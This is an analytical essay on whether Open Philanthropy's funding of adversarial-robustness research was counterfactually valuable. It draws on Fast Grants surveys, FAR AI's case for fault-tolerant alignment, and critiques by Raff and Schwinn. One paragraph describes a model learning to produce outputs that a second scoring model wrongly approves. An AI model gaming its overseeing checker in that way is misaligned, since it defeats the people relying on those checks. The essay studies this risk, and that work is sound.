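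Fast Grants also shows why the wealth of other funders doesn't prove that a grant displaced their money. The founders had expected scientists at top universities to find money easily, and were surprised that many of their recipients there had little or no other funding when they applied. A Yale team that developed a successful saliva test could not get money in time from its own school of public health, although Yale's endowment was over $30 billion. However, the robustness grants of 2021 were not a response to an emergency, and a professor could plan around NSF's usual schedule.

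Of the recipients, 78% also told Fast Grants that they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and 62% said they would pursue work outside their usual field. That fits the Howard Hughes results, but these scientists were imagining money they could spend on any subject. Open Philanthropy's grants let grantees choose their methods but fixed the subject, which most of them had already chosen.

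Fast Grants could also have asked the applicants it rejected, who outnumbered recipients by more than twenty to one, whether they did the work anyway. If half of them had done so within a year, the 64% figure would look far too high. A funder of robustness research could ask each candidate, before deciding, which other proposals they have under review, how many students they would take without the grant, and what those students would work on. Candidates would still have a reason to exaggerate, but the funder could compare their answers with what happened to those it rejected.

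### Was the subject too crowded?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (March 2023), FAR AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, argued for putting effort into "fault-tolerant alignment" instead of robustness. Fault-tolerant alignment means ways to make AI systems do what people intend even when some of the models involved can be fooled. FAR AI noted that machine-learning researchers had given robustness significant attention but made only modest progress. It considered fault-tolerant alignment highly neglected and plausibly workable, but admitted that the idea needed more development.

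FAR AI still thought robustness mattered. It gave only a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI transforms the world, and a 35% chance that they never would. Its argument was about where the next researcher or dollar would do the most good. It was also writing after Open Philanthropy had made its awards with known dates, so the foundation's own funding had helped a little to make the subject look crowded. The argument applies to the earlier grants mainly because governments and companies were already funding so much of the work in 2020.

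A crowded subject has diminishing returns on average but can still contain questions that few people study. FAR AI's own researchers, for example, trained a program to play against KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. They used less than 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo, and their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Some people had hoped that models would lose such weaknesses as they became more capable, and this work tested that hope much better than another experiment on small photographs would have. Even so, a group at DeepMind was doing similar work at about the same time.

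It is hard to judge whether Open Philanthropy found questions of this kind, because most of its notices name only the general subject. Jia's research on text may be an example, since it was largely outside GARD's scope. A grant to improve adversarial training on photographs would be harder to defend on these grounds.

Some AI safety researchers reply that the field is growing and will need more subjects, because the few now in fashion can't absorb everyone who wants to join. They argue that robustness should count as safety research because progress on it would make AI systems safer, though they don't claim it is the best choice for any one person. This is a good reason to include robustness in courses and research agendas, but a weaker one for having paid established professors, who were already working on it and could already recruit students to it. The argument is stronger for fellowships,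 which reach people earlier. Open Philanthropy chose Raghunathan for its first class of AI fellows in 2018, when she was in the second year of her doctorate, and gave the fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable. But she too was already interested in making machine-learning systems provably reliable.

Growth also affects how much a funder loses when its grant displaces other money. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, has written that a shortage of staff held back its grantmaking and that it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. He seems to be describing a period after the robustness grants. If the same was true earlier, the foundation gave up little by risking some displacement, because it had few better uses for the money that year. But the robustness laboratories that were ready to fund were also the most attractive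 to other funders.

The foundation's own priorities were mixed. A draft of Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021), with a deadline that December, lists four research directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and truthful AI. Robustness to attacks is not among them, though the foundation may have thought that the several robustness awards it made in August already covered the subject. By 2024, 68% of its $28 million for technical safety went to evaluations and benchmarks, according to *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count of its grants. The rest was split among many subjects, including robustness. Spending outside evaluations had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The staff shortage that Favaloro described may explain some of that fall, so the fall doesn't prove that the foundation had lost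 faith in robustness.

### Was more of this research worth having?

Funding research that is of little use has little counterfactual impact, even if nobody else would have paid for it.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most real applications have no immediate need for robust models, because attacks are unlikely or the company can stop them more cheaply by changing the system around the model. For example, cryptographic signatures can protect training data from tampering.

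Raff and colleagues set out the trade-off in a 2023 preprint. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy it would lose by becoming robust, and p the share of its inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on normal ones. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust model is worth having only if

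z < A × p.

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company should accept a loss of no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. In Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10, the most robust model is 5.9 points less accurate on untouched images than the best ordinary one, so attacks would have to make up about 6% of inputs to justify using it. The robust model fails on about a quarter of attacked images, which raises the threshold to about 7%. Training it may also take hundreds of times as much computing.

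The threshold is lower if an attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. A borrower whose loan a model approves by mistake may still repay it, but a fraudster will move the money out of reach. Raff and colleagues accept that some companies need robust models for reasons like this.

The argument from Raff and colleagues is strong for companies today, but safety funders had another use in mind. Many plans for controlling advanced AI rely on a second model to score or check the main one. Training rewards the main model for high scores, so it may learn to produce whatever the second model wrongly approves. FAR AI considers this risk high for several leading methods. In these systems the search for mistakes is part of training, and attacks could make up far more than 7% of inputs. This makes robustness more valuable to a safety funder than to a bank, provided that methods developed for photographs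 also work on such systems, which is far from certain. Safety researchers could also design around the weakness, as Raff and colleagues recommend to companies. Fault-tolerant alignment applies much the same idea to advanced AI.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) are more critical of the research itself. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, they write that later tests showed most new defences were flawed, and that these defences contributed "little measurable progress to the field". They blame researchers for pursuing better benchmark scores without testing their defences properly. Co-author Stephen Casper's project on latent adversarial training received money from Open Philanthropy, so the criticism comes partly from within the group that safety donors supported.

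An extra defence of that kind may have negative value, because other researchers must spend time breaking it. Breaking a defence is still useful if it requires a new kind of attack, because that reveals a weakness the field had missed. But Schwinn and colleagues point out that testers often needed only standard attacks that were available when the defence came out. In those cases, the defence's inventors could have run the attacks themselves, and the field learned little beyond the need for better testing.

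That lesson led to improvements. Researchers wrote guidelines for testing, agreed on standard benchmarks, and adopted simple checks, such as confirming that an attacker with no limits always succeeds. Some of this applies to language models, including the principle that a defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret, but other parts apply poorly. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by swapping in a different picture, whereas automated attacks on language models often fail where a patient human succeeds. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence that a language model is safe.

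Several of Open Philanthropy's grantees did this more valuable kind of work. Wagner, Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry broke other people's defences, and Hein improved the standard tests. The criticism therefore applies less to them than to the average researcher whose defence failed. But neither Wagner's 2018 paper nor *RobustBench* lists Open Philanthropy among its funders, so the foundation can't take credit for those two results. It could reasonably hope that the same people would do equally useful work with its money.
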